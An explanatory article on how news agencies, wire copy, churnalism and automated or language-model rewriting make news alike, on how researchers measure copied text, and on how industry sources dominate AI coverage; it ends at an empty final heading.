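# Automated news syndication and the sameness of public information about AI

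## How one story reaches many news outlets

Automated news syndication is the use of software to write, rewrite and distribute news text that many outlets then publish. The software is recent, but newspapers set up the first joint agencies in the 1830s and 1840s to make foreign correspondence cheaper, as Boumans, Trilling and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Agency Makes the (Online) News World Go Round*. Since then, a few organisations have gathered much of the news that newspapers, broadcasters and websites publish. News about artificial intelligence spreads in the same way as other news. When a company announces a model or a researcher publishes a worrying test result, dozens of outlets soon carry the story, though perhaps only two or three reporters have read the original document or spoken to anyone involved.

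News agencies are at the centre of this trade. They are also called wire services, a name left over from the telegraph. The US-based Associated Press (AP), Reuters and Agence France-Presse (AFP) work worldwide, while smaller agencies, such as Denmark's Ritzau, mostly serve the press of one country. Journalists call the text an agency sends to its clients "wire copy".

### Why outlets share reporters

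A report from a distant courtroom costs about the same to produce whether one newspaper prints it or a thousand do. For that reason, New York newspapers founded the Associated Press in the mid-nineteenth century to split the cost of reporting outside their own territory.

In 1918, AP served about 950 daily papers and spent roughly $3.5 million a year, which it charged to its members. An even split would have cut the cost to less than $3,700 a paper. Each member also had to send its local news to AP and to nobody else. That year the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on a dispute between AP and a commercial rival, the International News Service, which had been taking AP's stories from early editions and selling them to its own customers. The rival itself argued in its filing that a newspaper could get world news in only two practical ways, by pooling costs with other papers or by buying from an agency.

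The justices also said that a writer can own the wording of an article, but nobody can own the facts in it. They still barred the rival from selling AP's fresh news, even in rewritten form, because the two companies competed for the same business. But the distinction explains why rewriting has always been attractive, since an outlet can put the same facts in new words and publish an article that looks like its own.

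News agencies now sell more than text. The Associated Press (AP) advertises 5,000 pieces of journalism a day, 80% of them visual, along with audio and data. According to Ponsford's *News agency sacks 90% of clients due to 'terminal' business model* (2020), big agencies usually charge a subscription for unlimited use, while small specialist agencies send stories out widely and charge for each one an outlet uses. Ownership also varies, as AP is a cooperative, media companies own Britain's Press Association (PA), and many national agencies depend on governments in some way. LSE's *National news agencies in Europe face an uncertain future without public support* (2019) reported state involvement in two-thirds of the agencies that took part in a survey by researchers at the London School of Economics. The researchers also found that general news no longer made a profit on its own anywhere they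 looked.

Bauder (2026) reported in *AP says it will offer buyouts* that big newspaper companies, which once supplied most of AP's revenue, now supply 10%. AP's revenue from technology companies has grown by 200% in four years. The agency leased part of its text archive to OpenAI in 2023, and in 2025 Google contracted with it to deliver news through the Gemini chatbot.

### Press releases, wire copy and syndicated features

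Newsrooms receive several kinds of ready-made text that can look much alike on the page, including press releases and wire copy. Companies, universities, police forces and campaign groups send out press releases free of charge to get coverage. The writer of a press release may be scrupulous but works for the subject of the story. Wire copy comes from news agency journalists, who have no stake in the subject and write for many clients at once. Clients may cut the copy, add a local quotation or write a new headline.

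Syndication means supplying the same finished piece to several outlets under licence. The piece can be a column, a feature or a whole news article, and the supplier may itself be a newspaper. *Newspaper escapes liability over wire service story* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1996) describes such a case. In 1986 the San Jose Mercury News ran an article in which the baseball pitcher Steve Howe discussed his father's drinking. The Detroit Free Press got the article through a wire service owned by two newspaper groups and printed it too.

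How much a newsroom checks a story should depend on whether it came from a press release or a wire agency. An earlier edition of *Section 03 Accuracy*, in the BBC's editorial guidelines, allowed staff to rely on an agency report if a BBC correspondent could substantiate it or if staff attributed it to a reputable agency. It called for a clear editorial justification and a label when material came from people with a personal or professional interest in the subject. That stricter rule should apply to an AI company's announcement about its own model.

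### The chain, and who checks what

A story typically goes through six steps before it reaches a reader. Some stories skip steps, and one journalist may handle several steps in ten minutes.

| Step | What happens | Who is supposed to check |
|---|---|---|
| First source | A company, laboratory, court or researcher makes something known | The source, which often has an interest in the outcome |
| Agency or press office | An agency reporter writes wire copy, or a press office sends out a release | The agency's reporter and editor; for a release, only the press office |
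| Outlet | An editor picks the item from the day's incoming material | The editor, who judges whether the supplier deserves trust |
| Rewriting | A journalist or a language model shortens the text, adds to it or changes its angle | A journalist, who compares the new version with the old |
| Publication | The outlet runs the story under its own name | The editor, who answers for it to readers, courts and regulators |
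| Redistribution | Apps, search engines and AI assistants show, quote or summarise the story | Seldom a journalist; the operator mostly relies on the outlet |

Redistribution of news is growing quickly. In late 2026 Apple offered more than 20 news organisations a partnership to carry their journalism through its Siri AI assistant, according to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers* (2026).

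Outlets check wire copy very little. Boumans and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, write that news media generally do not question an agency's facts. American libel law allows this. When Steve Howe's father sued the Detroit Free Press, a Michigan appeals court held that the paper had no duty to verify a reputable agency's article when it had no reason to doubt it. The judges reasoned that no local newsroom could check every agency story and still deliver up-to-the-minute news.

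According to the Digital Media Law Project's *Wire Service Defense*, the wire service defence generally protects an outlet that republishes a false story if the story came from a reputable agency, the outlet did not know it was false, nothing in the text gave grounds for doubt, and the outlet did not substantially alter it. Not every state recognises the defence. Because of the last condition, a newspaper that rewrites a false story probably loses protection it might have had if it had reprinted the story word for word. The same seems to apply to an outlet that puts wire copy through a language model, although the rule predates the practice.

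Judges worried about republication before news wires existed. In an 1811 Pennsylvania case, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Everything Old Is New Again, Part MDCCCXI* (2025), the judge warned that an editor could plant a libel in an obscure, distant paper and then reprint it with impunity in the victim's own neighbourhood.

British press regulation puts more of the burden on the outlet. The Editors' Code, as Press Gazette quotes it, makes editors and publishers responsible for the work of outside contributors as well as staff. In February 2015 several Scottish papers wrongly reported that a dentist had won £50,000 from a patient in a defamation case. The dentist had dropped the case and had to pay costs. News Sniffer's *Ipso upholds two complaints, but treats each newspaper differently*, a saved copy of a column by the media commentator Roy Greenslade, attributed the mistake to agency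 copy from a normally reliable reporter. Ponsford (2015), in *Herald ordered by IPSO to say sorry*, traced it further back, to a court clerk who had reportedly misinformed a freelance journalist. The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), the regulator for most British newspapers, nevertheless told The Herald in Glasgow to republish its correction, this time with an apology.

IPSO has been more lenient when the supplier was a public authority. iMediaEthics reported a ruling in which IPSO found that a paper was entitled to rely on a police press release, even though the resulting article gave a significantly misleading impression of the complainant's offence.

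### Churnalism

Critics use the term "churnalism" for journalism that recycles press releases and agency copy with little or no independent reporting or attempt at verification. This definition comes from the journalism lecturer Tony Harcup, and Boumans and colleagues adopt it.

Waseem Zakir, a business journalist at BBC Scotland, coined the word "churnalism". Harcup (2008), in *Reporters need to ask what they're not being told*, recalled asking Zakir what it meant. Zakir told him that reporters had once gone out and found their own stories, but now "You get copy coming in on the wires and reporters churn it out". Popik's word-history entry, *Churnalism (churn + journalism)*, documents that Harcup included the word in a 2004 textbook. Few people used it until the Guardian writer Nick Davies built his book *Flat Earth News* (2008) around the idea.

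Davies argued that owners had cut staff and raised output until honest reporters could no longer leave their desks. His evidence included a study he had commissioned from Cardiff University, which traced most home news in five national papers at least partly to agencies or press releases, and a young regional reporter's work diary. Davies wrote in *Churnalism has taken the place of what we should be doing* that the reporter produced 48 stories in one 45.5-hour week, an average of just under an hour each. The reporter spent three hours of that week out of the office and met four people face to face.

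The diary covers one person's week, and not everyone in journalism accepted the picture it gave. Ponsford (2008), in *Journalism or 'churnalism'*, granted that it sounded like life on a regional daily but asked whether journalism had always involved some churning. He suggested that reporters who handle routine items quickly have more time for stories that need digging. Harcup shared Davies's worry but questioned why the Cardiff study had grouped agency copy with public relations material. The objection has some force, because a paper that prints either one unchanged has done no reporting, but AP copy was at least reported by someone independent of the subject.

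### From templates to language models

The churning reporter Zakir describes still read each item before passing it on. Two generations of software have since taken over parts of that work, and they fail in different ways.

Template software turns structured data, such as a spreadsheet, into sentences. *Automating the News* (Diakopoulos, 2019) compares its simplest form to the party game Mad Libs. A person writes the text in advance and leaves gaps, and the program fills them with numbers. AP, which made the method famous, announced on 30 June 2014 that it would automate most of its reports on American companies' quarterly earnings. Its journalists had been writing about 300 of these each quarter. Colford, in *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*, put the new maximum at 4,400, each 150 to 300 words long.

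Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom* describes how the system worked. Analysts at Zacks Investment Research compiled the figures from regulatory filings, share prices and press releases. A program called Wordsmith, from the company Automated Insights, then assembled the story under rules that AP's business editors had helped to write. The editors had to turn a reporter's hunches into numbers, such as how far actual profit had to be from expected profit for the gap to count as large. That threshold determined the choice of words and whether a disappointing result went into the headline. For the first quarter, editors read every story before it went out. After that, most went onto the wire without human review.

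Automation also freed about a fifth of the business staff's time, by AP's estimate, and gave clients stories about local employers that AP had stopped covering in the cutbacks of the 2000s. Reporters at the Battle Creek Enquirer, in the Michigan home town of the cereal maker Kellogg, started with the automated story and added local context.

The system also made mistakes. In July 2015 Netflix split each of its shares into seven. The data feed did not reflect the split, so the automated story contained the false claims that the share price had fallen 71% and that earnings per share had missed analysts' expectations. AP corrected the story, but uncorrected copies stayed on the sites of outlets that had already published it. AP editors said that only two published errors had come from the program itself, that the rest came from bad data, and that the overall error rate was lower than when people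 wrote the stories. They declined to give exact figures, so outsiders cannot test the comparison.

A language model is an AI system that generates text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. It works without a spreadsheet or prewritten sentences. An editor can paste in any article, press release or court judgment and get back a version that is shorter, simpler or written for another audience. In AI rewriting, the outlet publishes that version.

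Template software and language models make different errors because they work differently. The Netflix story was false, but it matched its data. Every number came from a field that somebody had filled in, and every phrase came from a list that editors had approved, so correct data and sound rules would have produced a correct story. A language model can introduce errors even when its source is correct, because no fixed rule ties each sentence of the output to a sentence of the input. The model usually reproduces the content well, but it sometimes adds a statement or quotation that the source does not support, which researchers call a hallucination. It can also drop a qualifier, a detail that limits a finding, such as "in a simulation". Template software cannot drop a qualifier from an article because it works from data fields, not articles.

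Errors are also fixed differently. When AP's editors found a fault in testing, developers changed the rule and the fault stopped. A language model has no such rule to change, and it may make a different error, or none, the next time it rewrites the same article. But a model trained on a lot of business news might well have flagged a 71% fall in Netflix shares as implausible, which Wordsmith had no rule to do.

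### Three kinds of sameness

Researchers call it homogenization when coverage in different outlets becomes more alike. Coverage can become more alike in wording, when outlets print the same sentences; in sources, when their facts and quotations come from the same people or documents; and in viewpoint, when they interpret the news the same way. The three often occur together, and it is easy to measure one and draw conclusions about another.

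News coverage can be uniform in its wording, its sources or its viewpoint, and uniformity in one does not guarantee uniformity in the others. Suppose an AI company announces a tutoring program and says that pupils who used it learned arithmetic twice as fast. If ten newspapers each have the press release rewritten by a reporter or a language model, the articles may share hardly a sentence, yet every fact in them comes from the company. If the papers instead send reporters to ten different schools and every reporter writes about the bright future of AI tutoring, the wording and sources differ but the viewpoint is the same. If all ten print the same agency story quoting the company, a sceptical researcher and a teachers' union, the text is identical, but a reader of any one paper gets three opinions instead of the one in the rewritten press release.

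The media scholar Chris Paterson, whom Boumans and colleagues quote, was referring to the kind of variety that comes from rewriting a press release when he described online news as "the dangerous illusion of multiple perspectives which actually emanate from very few sources". Software that looks only for shared sentences would miss the common source.

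## How much news is copied and how researchers measure it

Estimates of the share of news articles that come from agencies run from 1% to 75%. The share does vary between outlets, but much of the spread comes from how researchers count. Some look for a credit to the agency, some compare texts by eye, and some use software that measures shared phrases, shared vocabulary or the number of changes between two texts.

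### Counting credits

The easiest method is to read bylines and credit lines. *Investigating ‘Churnalism’ in Real-Time News*, by Van Hout and Van Leuven, describes one such study of 4,515 foreign news articles in four Belgian newspapers between 1995 and 2010. Agency copy appeared in 25% of them, recycled articles from other media in 20.5% and public relations material in 11.1%. The researchers counted a source only if the article named it, so the count is easy to repeat but misses any source the newspaper didn't credit.

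Counting agency credits misses more copied news at some outlets than at others, because outlets differ in how often they credit the agency. Boumans and colleagues checked Dutch articles from 2014 that matched the copy of the national agency, Algemeen Nederlands Persbureau (ANP). The website of de Volkskrant, a quality daily, credited ANP in 95% of these articles, and its print edition did so in 70%. De Telegraaf, the largest popular paper, never credited ANP, so a credit count would put its reliance on the agency at zero.

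Archives can also understate copying. Because of licensing agreements, the LexisNexis database listed a US agency story only once, no matter how many newspapers had printed it. Google News did find the reprints for some years, and a comparison of the two, cited by Boumans and colleagues, suggested that LexisNexis lacked half or more of the stories in major newspapers.

### Comparing texts by hand

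The best-known figures come from *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, a Cardiff University study that Nick Davies used in *Flat Earth News*. Lewis, Williams and colleagues collected all 2,207 domestic news items that the Guardian, Independent, Times, Telegraph and Daily Mail published in two weeks of spring 2006, and added 402 items from radio and television. For each item, they searched for agency copy, press releases and earlier reports in other media, then judged how much of the item depended on that material.

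One item was a front-page Telegraph story about broken sewer pipes at Wembley stadium, credited to a staff reporter. Most of its main facts and quotations were in the Press Association's copy from the day before. The rest had already appeared in the Sun and the Evening Standard.

Stabe (2008), in *‘Churnalism’ or journalism*, announced the release of the full report in the week that Press Gazette serialised Davies's book. People have since quoted the report's main result as "half", "60%", "70%" and "80%". All four figures can be derived from the report's tables, but they measure different things.

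| Share of the 2,207 press items | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| 1% | Items that credited an agency |
| 30% | Items that repeated agency copy or other media's reports almost directly |
| 49% | The 30%, plus 19% that relied mainly on such material |
| 70% | The 49%, plus 21% that used some of it |
| 19% | Items wholly or mainly from public relations material |
| 60% | Items wholly or mainly from agencies, other media or public relations |
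| 80% | Items with any material from those sources |
| 12% | Items with none (the other 8% were unclear) |

The 49% and the 19% add up to more than 60% because some items are in both groups, usually when an agency had passed on a press release. The researchers wrote 47% in their summary where their table gives 49%, and did not explain the difference. They may have confused the 49% with the share of press items that repeated at least some Press Association copy, which was 47%.

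The Cardiff study's 49% covers "wires/other media", which includes rival newspapers and broadcasters, though people who quote it often attribute all of it to agencies. The 70% excludes press releases, but Van Hout and Van Leuven apply it to all ready-made material, for which the figure is 80%.

*A compromised Fourth Estate?* and *Four rumours and an explanation*, both journal articles by Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008), also use the same data. All three publications report a single study of five newspapers over two weeks.

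Comparing stories by hand catches rewritten copy that a credit count would miss, but it relies on judgement. A reporter and an agency can come away from the same press conference with the same quotations, so matching quotations do not prove copying. Lewis and colleagues acknowledged this but thought it an unlikely explanation, because most journalists look at the wires when they write. The work is also very slow, which is why later researchers turned to software.

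### How software matches two texts

Suppose an agency sends out "The regulator fined the company for hiding the accident" and a newspaper prints "The regulator punished the company over an undisclosed accident." A person would say that both report the same event and that the second may well be a rewrite of the first. Three common methods of matching text each give a different result for this pair.

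The first method looks for shared word sequences. The software cuts each text into overlapping runs of a fixed length, often five or seven words, and checks whether any run appears in both. The agency's nine-word sentence, for example, contains three runs of seven words. The longest run it shares with the newspaper's sentence is two words, so this method finds no copying.

Cosine similarity ignores word order. The software first drops common words such as "the", "for" and "over", which leaves five words in each sentence. Three of them ("regulator", "company" and "accident") appear in both. When every word occurs once and all count equally, the score is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the two lengths multiplied together:

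cosine similarity = 3 / √(5 × 5) = 0.6

Researchers working on Dutch and Latvian news have set the threshold for a match at 0.4, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.7. Our two sentences score 0.6, so they match at the two lower thresholds but not at the two higher ones. Real studies compare longer texts. They also give rare words more weight, because two articles that both contain "Wembley" are more likely to be related than two that both contain "company".

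The third method uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Counting whole words, it takes four replacements to get from the agency's sentence to the newspaper's. Boumans and colleagues convert the distance into what they call a churnalism index:

index = 1 − [d − (a − b)] / b

Here d is the number of edits, a is the length of the agency text and b is the length of the article. For our pair the index is 1 − 4/9, or 0.56. The term (a − b) offsets deletions, since cutting a text adds nothing to it. If a newspaper prints the first 200 words of a 500-word agency story unchanged, the 300 deletions cancel out and the index is 1. Boumans and colleagues read samples and found that texts scoring above 0.7 were nearly identical.

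Two more rewrites of the agency's sentence show where each method goes wrong.

| Newspaper's version | Shared seven-word runs | Shared five-word runs | Cosine similarity | Edit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator fined the company for concealing the accident | 0 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| The regulator punished the company over an undisclosed accident | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
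| The regulator cleared the company of hiding the accident | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

In the first row, the newspaper changed only the seventh word, which is part of every seven-word run, so the strictest test misses an almost perfect copy. A full article has hundreds of runs and would rarely escape detection this way. The text in the last row means the opposite of what the agency reported, yet it gets the same cosine score as the near copy. Two real articles with opposite conclusions would differ in many other words as well, but the score measures only vocabulary, not whether the texts agree.

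### What "up to 75%" means

Boumans and colleagues compared all 119,452 items that the Dutch news agency ANP released in 2014 with 247,161 articles from three Dutch national newspapers, their websites and the news site Nu.nl. They left out opinion, lifestyle and regional news. They counted an article as "initiated by" the agency if it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.65 with an ANP item from the same day or the two days before.

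By that test, 48.4% of all articles came from ANP. The often-quoted "up to 75%" is the figure for Nu.nl alone, the highest of any title. The average was 68% for online titles and 23% for print editions, which ranged from 12% at De Telegraaf and 16% at de Volkskrant to 48% at the free paper Metro. For the Volkskrant and Telegraaf websites, the researchers could collect only articles outside the paywall. Papers probably put more of their own reporting behind it, so the figures for those two sites may be somewhat higher than they would be if all their articles were counted.

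Nu.nl shows why one score is not enough. It took a larger share of its stories from ANP than any other title did, but its staff rewrote more of the text than usual, with an average edit index of 0.72, against 0.87 for online titles in general.

*A Gatekeeper among Gatekeepers* (Welbers, van Atteveldt and colleagues, 2018) examines political news in five Dutch national newspapers. The researchers compared 59,687 agency and newspaper articles, using only the nouns and names in the headline and first five sentences. To choose a similarity threshold, they had a coder read 450 pairs of articles without seeing the scores. A threshold of 0.4 was best at picking out pairs about the same event, and 0.7 was best at picking out full or partial copies.

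About 31% of the print articles from 1996, 2008 and 2013 met the lower threshold, meaning ANP had already covered the event. About 9% of the same articles met the higher threshold, meaning they looked like copies. Either figure could appear in a headline as the share of political news that "comes from" the agency.

Copying was evident online at either threshold. In the first half of 2013, full or partial copies of ANP items made up 50% to 75% of the political news on the four websites whose newspapers subscribed to the agency. Half of the copies went online within 12 minutes of ANP's release, which left little time for further reporting.

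The fifth newspaper, NRC Handelsblad, had cancelled its ANP contract in 2010, so it serves as a rough control. Its near-copies fell sharply, as expected, but many of the events it covered in 2013 still matched earlier ANP items at the 0.4 threshold. Its journalists may have followed ANP through other papers' websites, or simply reported the same political events a few hours later. Matches at this lower threshold therefore indicate a shared news agenda, and copying is only one possible cause.

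Welbers and colleagues also tested whether relying on one agency makes newspapers more alike. It mostly did not in print, where editors picked different ANP stories and the overlap between most pairs of papers was below 30%. Online, three sites drew on the same ANP items more than 90% of the time. One company owned all three and had a central editorial board for their general news, so the agency was not the only reason they were alike.

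Staff cuts do not fully explain why newspapers rely on news agencies. The Dutch news agency ANP's influence on print rose between 1996 and 2008 but not between 2008 and 2013, when Dutch newspapers were cutting hundreds of jobs.

### Why the French and Anglo-American figures disagree

Two large studies used exact word matching and reached very different estimates of how much news content is original. Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017), in *The Production of Information in an Online World*, collected 2.55 million documents that 86 French news outlets and the agency Reuters published online in 2013. In a 2019 revision, they estimated that 32.6% of the content was original. Nicholls (2019), in *Detecting Textual Reuse in News Stories, At Scale*, examined about 163,000 articles from leading American and British news sites in spring 2017 and estimated that 70.1% of the content was original.

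National habits may account for part of the gap, but the two studies also measured different sets of articles. Cagé and colleagues used software to group articles about the same event, and kept the 25,215 events that at least two outlets had covered in more than ten documents. Their main analysis used the 851,864 documents about those events and left out the other two-thirds, many of them local stories that only one outlet covered. The French figure therefore describes heavily covered news, where copying is most likely. Nicholls kept everything his outlets published and treated any article with less than 5% overlap as wholly original.

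Estimates can differ even between versions of the same study. Nicholls cites a mean of 39% non-original text from a 2015 draft of the French paper, whereas the 2019 revision implies about 67%. Anyone quoting the French result should say which version it comes from.

Cagé and colleagues also found that a quarter of the stories appeared on another outlet's site in under four minutes. Because subscribers are entitled to use agency text, the researchers also calculated copying without it and found that an average of 16% of a document's text came from competitors. Only 3.4% of documents named the competitor they had copied from. When one outlet copied from another's article, it took 9.4% of the text on average, so most copying between competitors consists of lifted paragraphs and quotations.

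Readers seem to notice originality, at least a little. Articles whose proportion of original text was 50 percentage points higher were shared about 40% more on Facebook. This compares articles on the same event and accounts for differences between outlets, but better reporting may lead to both more original text and more readers. Cagé has sat on the board of Agence France-Presse since November 2015, which she disclosed in the paper.

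Nicholls separated the kinds of overlap more finely, using seven-word runs and 125,508 items from AP, AFP, the Press Association and Reuters. Of the articles' text, 27.3% came from the agencies, 1.4% was shared quotations and 1.1% was unexplained overlap between outlets. Most heavy users of wire copy credited it, unlike the British papers of 2006. Some of the agency share is there because the Washington Post and Mail Online chose to post large volumes of wire stories unedited.

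He also found that light editing easily defeats exact matching. The Mirror and the Telegraph had quoted the same politician ruling out television debates, but their versions differed by a "the", an "actually" and a "with", so the seven-word test matched only eight words of the quotation.

Press releases accounted for 0.05% of the text, whereas the Cardiff team traced 19% of items wholly or mainly to public relations. Nicholls did not conclude from this that journalists had stopped using releases. His collection came from one distributor, PR Newswire, and public relations firms increasingly write to individual reporters instead. His search for matching seven-word runs would also miss releases that reporters had rewritten.

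### One story in Latvia

*Pulling a rabbit out of a hat* (Šķestere, 2025) examines news coverage of a reform that cut the number of Latvia's municipalities from 119 to 43 despite strong local resistance. Latvia is a small country with only one national news agency, LETA. Šķestere compared 1,434 LETA items from January 2019 to July 2020 with 1,318 articles on the country's leading news websites.

With a cosine threshold of 0.5, LETA items had prompted 47% of the articles. By edit distance, 37% were nearly word for word the same, so websites that took a story from LETA usually changed little. The 47% would probably have been lower with the 0.65 threshold that Boumans and colleagues used, and higher with the 0.4 that Welbers and colleagues used for shared events.

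The public broadcaster's site had the lowest average edit score, 0.33, and apollo.lv, a commercial site, had the highest, 0.77, though Šķestere had only 43 articles from apollo.lv. The broadcaster's editor told her that a stronger newsroom needs the agency less. The study covers one subject in one country, and agency reporting probably suits a reform that unfolds through official announcements better than it suits most stories.

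### Paraphrase and translation

The software described so far compares words, so it misses thorough rewrites and translations. Newer tools compare meaning. A neural network turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, even in different languages. The tools then compare these lists using cosine similarity.

Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Rewrite the News*, used this method on the Slovenian Press Agency, which has few correspondents abroad and builds much of its foreign news from other agencies' reports. They compared 1,037 of its English-language articles with 237,551 items from 15 foreign agencies in seven languages. The first pass found 8,432 pairs of matching sentences, and 1,087 remained after they removed cases where the Slovenian article came first and kept only the earliest foreign source for each sentence.

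Only 4.4% of the matches were simple one-to-one pairs. In the rest, journalists had apparently merged, split or summarised sentences, often from several sources, and they tended to write their own opening paragraphs. Kuntur and colleagues report that 52% of Slovenian articles contained reused material, but their table lists 387 such articles, which would be 37%.

The method cannot tell a rewrite from another sentence on the same subject, and this weakness matters more than the exact percentage. When the researchers tested it on known paraphrases and on similar-looking pairs that were not paraphrases, both kinds scored above 0.7 on average. Measuring AI rewriting, which can change nearly every phrase, presents the same problem.

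### In defence of wire copy

These numbers don't show that readers are worse off. Nicholls points out that outlets buy wire copy to print it, and that it lets them cover far more than their own staff could. Boumans and colleagues worry more about the agency's dominance, but they still call agencies high-quality sources and see nothing inherently wrong with using their copy. Without an agency report from a regional court or a distant election, an outlet would usually have no report at all. When the outlet credits the agency, readers at least know who did the work.

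The editors Šķestere interviewed made the same case from experience. The public broadcaster's editor uses LETA to fill gaps during staff holidays. The editor of tvnet.lv, a commercial site, saw no alternative to relying on the agency and said commercial media would find it very hard to work without one. Boumans and colleagues warn that the collapse of the Dutch agency ANP, which gets no state support and has gone through several rounds of layoffs, would leave the country's news sites largely empty.

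The defence is weaker when the agency has done little reporting itself. Of the 259 items the Cardiff team traced entirely to public relations, 47% closely followed wire copy, which suggests that many of the releases reached the newspapers through agencies. Press Association reporters said they wrote up to ten stories a day.

Literal copying of press releases seems rarer in the Netherlands and Latvia. Boumans found that only one of 6,147 Dutch agency articles about organisations reproduced a press release. In Latvia, about a quarter of LETA's items on the municipal reform resembled a release, but only about 3% copied one. Agency journalists mostly rewrite what public relations people send them, but these figures don't show whether they also check it.

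Readers can also get an incomplete account when every item is accurate. LETA's editor told Šķestere that the agency does not ask all parties for their opinion before it publishes. It sends out the pieces one by one and expects each outlet to combine them into a full account, which a website that posts the items as they arrive does not do.

### What matching cannot show about accuracy

These studies compare articles with one another, so they don't show whether copying makes news less accurate. To find that out, researchers would have to check both copied and original articles against the facts. Welbers and colleagues say they did not examine the quality of ANP's journalism or how well newspapers check it. An article with a high cosine score may repeat accurate agency reporting or the agency's mistakes, and a reporter who lowers the score by changing every sentence may improve the story or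 introduce a mistake.

Lewis and colleagues came closest to measuring how often reporters check facts. They searched 112 newspaper stories that rested on specific factual claims for corroboration in the text. They found none in 70% of the stories and thorough corroboration in 12%. These figures may miss some checks, because a reporter can confirm a fact by telephone without mentioning the call in the story.

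An article that matches a press release can also contain original reporting. Van Hout and Van Leuven describe a comparison of 138 press releases from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières with Belgian newspaper coverage. The comparison found 105 articles that clearly drew on the releases. In 76 of them, journalists had done further newsgathering and written more than half of the text themselves. A test that only checked whether an article had used a release would have counted all 105 the same way.

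A researcher has to be in the newsroom to see how reporters check their material. Van Hout spent time at the business desk of a Belgian national newspaper and, with the reporters' consent, recorded their keystrokes and screens as they turned press releases and agency copy into articles. He then played the recordings back and asked them to explain what they had done. This method can capture searches and deleted sentences that leave no trace in the published article, but it is so laborious that his core set came to 18 stories.

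## Who supplies the news about AI

Text-matching software can show that an article came from a news agency, but not where the agency got its facts. Researchers who study AI coverage usually work from published articles, recording whom journalists quoted, what events prompted the stories, and whether AI comes across as a benefit or a danger. In most of these studies, people from companies are the largest group of outside sources. Even so, the opinions about AI that reach readers differ considerably across countries and newspapers.

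### British coverage before ChatGPT

Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate*, published in 2018 for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford that is separate from the Reuters newsroom. Nearly 60% of the articles concerned an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice the academics' share and six times the government's. Most of these industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers. About one article in eight mentioned Elon Musk. Journalists often presented AI as the answer to problems from cancer to coffee delivery, and rarely asked whether something else might work better.

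The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* gives 33% as the share of articles based on industry sources. The institute's researchers later gave the same figure as industry's share of all the different sources they had counted. The later reading is probably right, because they counted the academics' 17% the same way.

The Reuters Institute's 2019 follow-up, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, gives reason to doubt that those academics balance the companies. It searched articles dating back to 1980 in 34 British and 80 American news outlets for the names of the 150 most cited AI scholars in each country. The ten most mentioned scholars received 77% of the mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States. More than half of the scholars in each country received none.

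Scholars with ties to a company got significantly more press, but scholars with more academic citations did not. Company-affiliated scholars made up 16% of the 300 scholars and received 64.8% of the news mentions, but only 18.3% of the academic citations. The Reuters Institute researchers warned that company ties could lead to press coverage or result from it, since technology companies had been hiring scholars who were already famous.

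Interviews with British technology journalists help explain the concentration. They described going back to people who had given them quick, usable quotes before. Some also admitted taking quotations from other outlets' articles or from press releases. A tabloid reporter said of this, "you're basically bridging the line with stealing". So ten articles may quote the same researcher though only one journalist has spoken to them.

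### More recent counts

*Concentrated, Corporate, and Camouflaged* (Tuasikal, 2024) similarly counted the sources in 777 articles that five major Indonesian news sites published between January and June 2024. Of the 1,025 sources, 55.6% came from business, 16.4% from government and 13% from academia. The AI industry was the subject of 58.9% of the articles, compared with 23.5% for AI's effects on society and work and 16.2% for misuse and regulation. Tuasikal concluded that the sites had let promotion pass as journalism. The source count alone cannot prove that, because a reporter can quote an executive and then challenge the claim, but the choice of subjects also supports the conclusion.

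In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in New York Times articles about AI from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. Barakat does not state how many articles the sample contained, so it is hard to judge how much weight to give the percentages. Barakat also objects that the newspaper called company staff "AI experts" but a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", as if real expertise were found inside the companies. But many readers probably take "outside" to mean independent, which would make the professor seem more credible.

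In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined 208 articles about AI that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published in the year to June 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. About 75% of the articles quoted at least one person from a company, and 64% quoted a researcher, programmer or other expert who did not work for one.

Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker analysed 1,588 articles from eight Swiss, German, British and American newspapers for *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (2025). Their coders marked every passage that interpreted AI, for instance as progress, an economic opportunity or an ethical problem, and noted who was speaking. Journalists themselves supplied 62.6% of the interpretations, economic actors 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and politicians 3.2%.

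| Coverage | What the researchers counted | Business | Academics or other experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six British outlets, 2018 study | Sources | 33% | 17% |
| Five Indonesian sites, early 2024 | Sources | 55.6% | 13% |
| The New York Times, early 2024 | People quoted | 67% | Not given separately |
| Three US newspapers, 2021–22 | Articles with at least one such source | 75% | 64% |
| Eight newspapers in four countries, 2020–22 | Interpretations of AI | 13.4% | 11.5% |

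The rows differ in country, outlet and unit, so the table does not show that industry's share has grown. Excluding journalists, business accounts for 36% of the interpretations in the last row and scientists for 31%. That business share is close to the 2018 British figure.

The 62.6% may also overstate how independently journalists think about AI. Coders recorded who was speaking in the article, not where the idea came from, so a reporter who rewrites a company's claim without quotation marks counts as the speaker.

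Zai and colleagues then repeated the count with software, which ranked politicians first at 32.8% and put journalists at 14.6%. The program counted named people and organisations that appeared as the subject of a sentence, so it included politicians whom an article merely discussed and missed reporters, who seldom name themselves. Sourcing studies may therefore not be comparable if people did the counting in one and software did it in another.

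### How sources affect the angle

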